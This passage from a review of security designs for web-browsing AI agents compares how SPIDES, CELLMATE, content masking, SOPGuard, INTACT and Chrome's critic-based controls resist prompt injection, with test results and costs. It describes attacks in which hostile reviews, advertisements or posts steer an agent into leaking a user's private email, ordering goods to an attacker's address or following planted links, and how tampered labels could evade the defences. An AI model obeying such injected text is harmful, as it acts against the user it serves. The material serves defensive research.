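In the kettle example, this produces almost the opposite result from SOPGuard. The agent can enter the friend's address at the shop without asking the user, provided the mail site marks the contacts page as trusted, because nothing a stranger wrote has influenced the decision. But if the agent opens the reviews to choose between kettles, the user has to approve the purchase.

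Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on a closed network of 28 imitation websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker whose instructions reached a model could dictate what the model did next. SPIDES blocked every attack. Depending on the model, between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, and between 4.6% and 6.8% against masking. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, which was not designed to stop attacks that aim to cause an unwanted action instead of a leak (half of the attacks) or attacks that stay within one site (nearly half).

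Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks, while undefended agents completed about 58% to 91%. SPIDES agents completed fewer tasks than undefended agents with three of the five models, but more with Claude Opus 5.5, because the model provider's safety filters had blocked some material that SPIDES kept hidden. SPIDES agents cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as undefended agents.

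### Limiting what the agent can send

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read anything but checks the requests it sends. It checks requests rather than clicks because a click on a particular spot could mean almost anything, while the web request that follows has a definite meaning, such as placing an order. Each website publishes a map of its requests and what they do, and the site or another trusted party uses the map to write a set of permissions.

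Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's instructions, but no web content, and selects the permissions the task needs. The user can correct the selection before confirming it. For the kettle, the permissions might let the agent view products, fill a cart and place an order totaling $50 or less. That limit alone would allow two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count the orders and refuse the second.

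To test whether CELLMATE enforces its limits, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attack goals on GitLab directly, as if the attacker had full control of the agent. The user's task only required permission to read and write in GitLab's issue discussions, and none of the attacks used an action that the task allowed. CELLMATE blocked all 12. A series of page visits took 7.25% to 15% longer with CELLMATE, depending on the size of the site's map.

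A model can also choose the wrong permissions. The three models tested chose the right ones in more than 94% of tasks in every category. On shopping tasks with details to fill in, such as a maximum price, they got both the permissions and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases. CELLMATE relies on the user to notice these mistakes.

CELLMATE can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action. If the permissions allow the agent to place one order of up to $50 but don't restrict the delivery address, a hostile page could make it order a $49 kettle to the attacker's address.

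The three systems that depend on website owners compare as follows:

| System | What it restricts | What it guarantees if the site's information is correct | What the site supplies | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted Content Masking | The text the agent can see | Strangers' text can't give the agent instructions | Labels for untrusted content | 1.05 to 1.84 times the price per task |
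| SPIDES | Actions after the agent has read strangers' text, and where private data may go | Strangers' text can't cause an important action or a leak without the user's approval | Labels for trust and for permitted readers | About twice the price per task |
| CELLMATE | The requests the agent can send | The agent can't take an action outside its permissions | A map of requests and their meanings | 7.25% to 15% more time to load pages |

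Nikolić et al. and Meng et al. both cite Content Security Policy as a precedent for asking website owners to supply security information. But most sites never adopted it, and most early policies gave no protection against injected scripts. Iqbal therefore argues that a defence shouldn't wait for website owners, and adds that they couldn't label everything anyway, because third-party scripts add content while the page is running. SOPGuard and INTACT need nothing from the site, so a browser maker could turn them on for everyone.

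### What Google announced for Chrome

In December 2025, Parker described how Google was limiting the agent in Chrome. The design combines several of these ideas and, like Chrome's earlier protections, requires no action from website owners.

For each task, Chrome's Agent Origin Sets divide the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds frames from unrelated origins, which removes many advertisements before the model sees the page. The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Iqbal points out that an advertisement still passes the origin check if an outside script writes it directly into the page.

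A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action that the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so the page's text can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to try another. When the model composes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever receives the request.

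The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Fixed rules enforce the check for sensitive sites. For purchases, payments and messages, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or leave the step to the user.

Chrome would probably restrict the agent buying the kettle to the mail site and the shop, and stop it at the payment page. It might not detect that a review had led the agent to choose a bad kettle, because the user did ask for a kettle.

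### Many useful tasks involve several sites

Under the strictest extension of the same-origin policy, which Trail of Bits proposes, an agent that has read content from one origin may send requests only to that origin, and an agent that has read from two or more may send none. The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it would make the kettle purchase impossible, because the agent couldn't place the order once it had read both the contacts and the shop's page.

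Trail of Bits also suggests running the agent in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. This would protect the user's accounts until the user logged in through that browser, and the kettle purchase requires logging in to the mail site. The company acknowledges that this added friction and the loss of access make agents less convenient.

Zverev and colleagues argue that the boundary between origins is the wrong one to guard, and support this with two cases from their tests. In the first, the agent had to check a discount on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES went without asking in 21 of them.

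In the other case, a hostile message on a social network instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile on the same network. SOPGuard did not request approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented every disclosure. The researchers chose these cases to support their argument, but 22 of their 56 tasks required moving data between sites, and an assistant that couldn't do that would probably be of little use.

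SPIDES can make this distinction only because the test sites supplied detailed labels, whereas a browser can determine a page's origin by itself. Even with the labels, SPIDES treats each origin as a single reader, so it can't always tell a permitted recipient from a forbidden one on the same site.

### When users approve requests out of habit

Nearly all of these systems depend at some point on a person's approval, and none of the tests measured how well people decide. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can always tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The attack success rates of zero for SOPGuard and SPIDES therefore hold only for users who refuse every harmful request.

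If a less careful user of INTACT approved half of the harmful requests, a rough estimate is that up to 6.4% of the attacks in Iqbal's test would lead to at least one action, compared with 73.1% for the conventional planner. That would still be a large improvement, but Iqbal's test did not measure how many harmful requests a real user would approve.

Habit is likely to make this worse because hostile pages are rare. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Suppose a user gives an agent ten tasks a day, and one task in a thousand exposes the agent to an attack that leads to a harmful request. Over 100 days, the user would answer about 1,840 harmless requests and one harmful one. Unlike Safe Browsing's warnings, these requests would be common and almost always harmless.

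SOPGuard asked for approval much less often, with 0.22 approvals per completed task, but it missed most of the attacks in the same test. INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of Iqbal's 1,091 ordinary tasks. In 80 of those, the third party was a cookie-consent service or the site's own second domain, so most of the requests would have gotten the user into the habit of clicking "approve".

The content of permission requests matters as well as their number. The SOPGuard pop-up names two sites, but a user could judge the request more easily if it also showed the address the agent was about to send. But showing more doesn't always help. Trail of Bits considers letting users review everything the agent is about to read, and warns that they might accept long documents blindly, which would turn the review into "security theater".

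CELLMATE avoids part of the problem by having the user confirm a $50 limit once, before the agent has read any hostile page. Ordinary code then enforces the limit. This works for limits the user can foresee, but not for questions that come up only during the task, such as whether an unfamiliar seller is acceptable.

### Hostile text on a site the user chose

A hostile review at the shop is the hardest case for origin-based systems, because the user has asked the agent to use that site. INTACT helps less here than with advertisements because it trusts everything the site's own server delivers, which usually includes reviews. Planning one element at a time would still prevent the review's text from influencing the decision about the purchase button. But if the review contained a link, the agent could follow it without asking the user.

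Combining the systems would cover more of the problem. Masking could prevent the agent from following instructions in the review, SPIDES could require approval for a purchase based on it, and CELLMATE could limit the loss to $50. An agent with all three might still buy a poor kettle because it relied on a false review, as a person might. Nobody has tested the combination, and each system would add its own costs and approval requests.

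Masking and INTACT also assume that the site's owner is honest, and SPIDES assumes this for sites on the user's trusted list. In past drive-by downloads, the owner usually was honest, and the attack came through a hacked server or an imported script. A script running with the site's privileges could change the labels that masking and SPIDES rely on, making an attacker's text appear to come from the site. Both teams leave such attacks to other defences. INTACT would treat what the script wrote as third-party content, but the script could tamper with INTACT's recording code, which runs on the page with the same privileges. Iqbal suggests moving the recording into the browser, where scripts on the page couldn't reach it.
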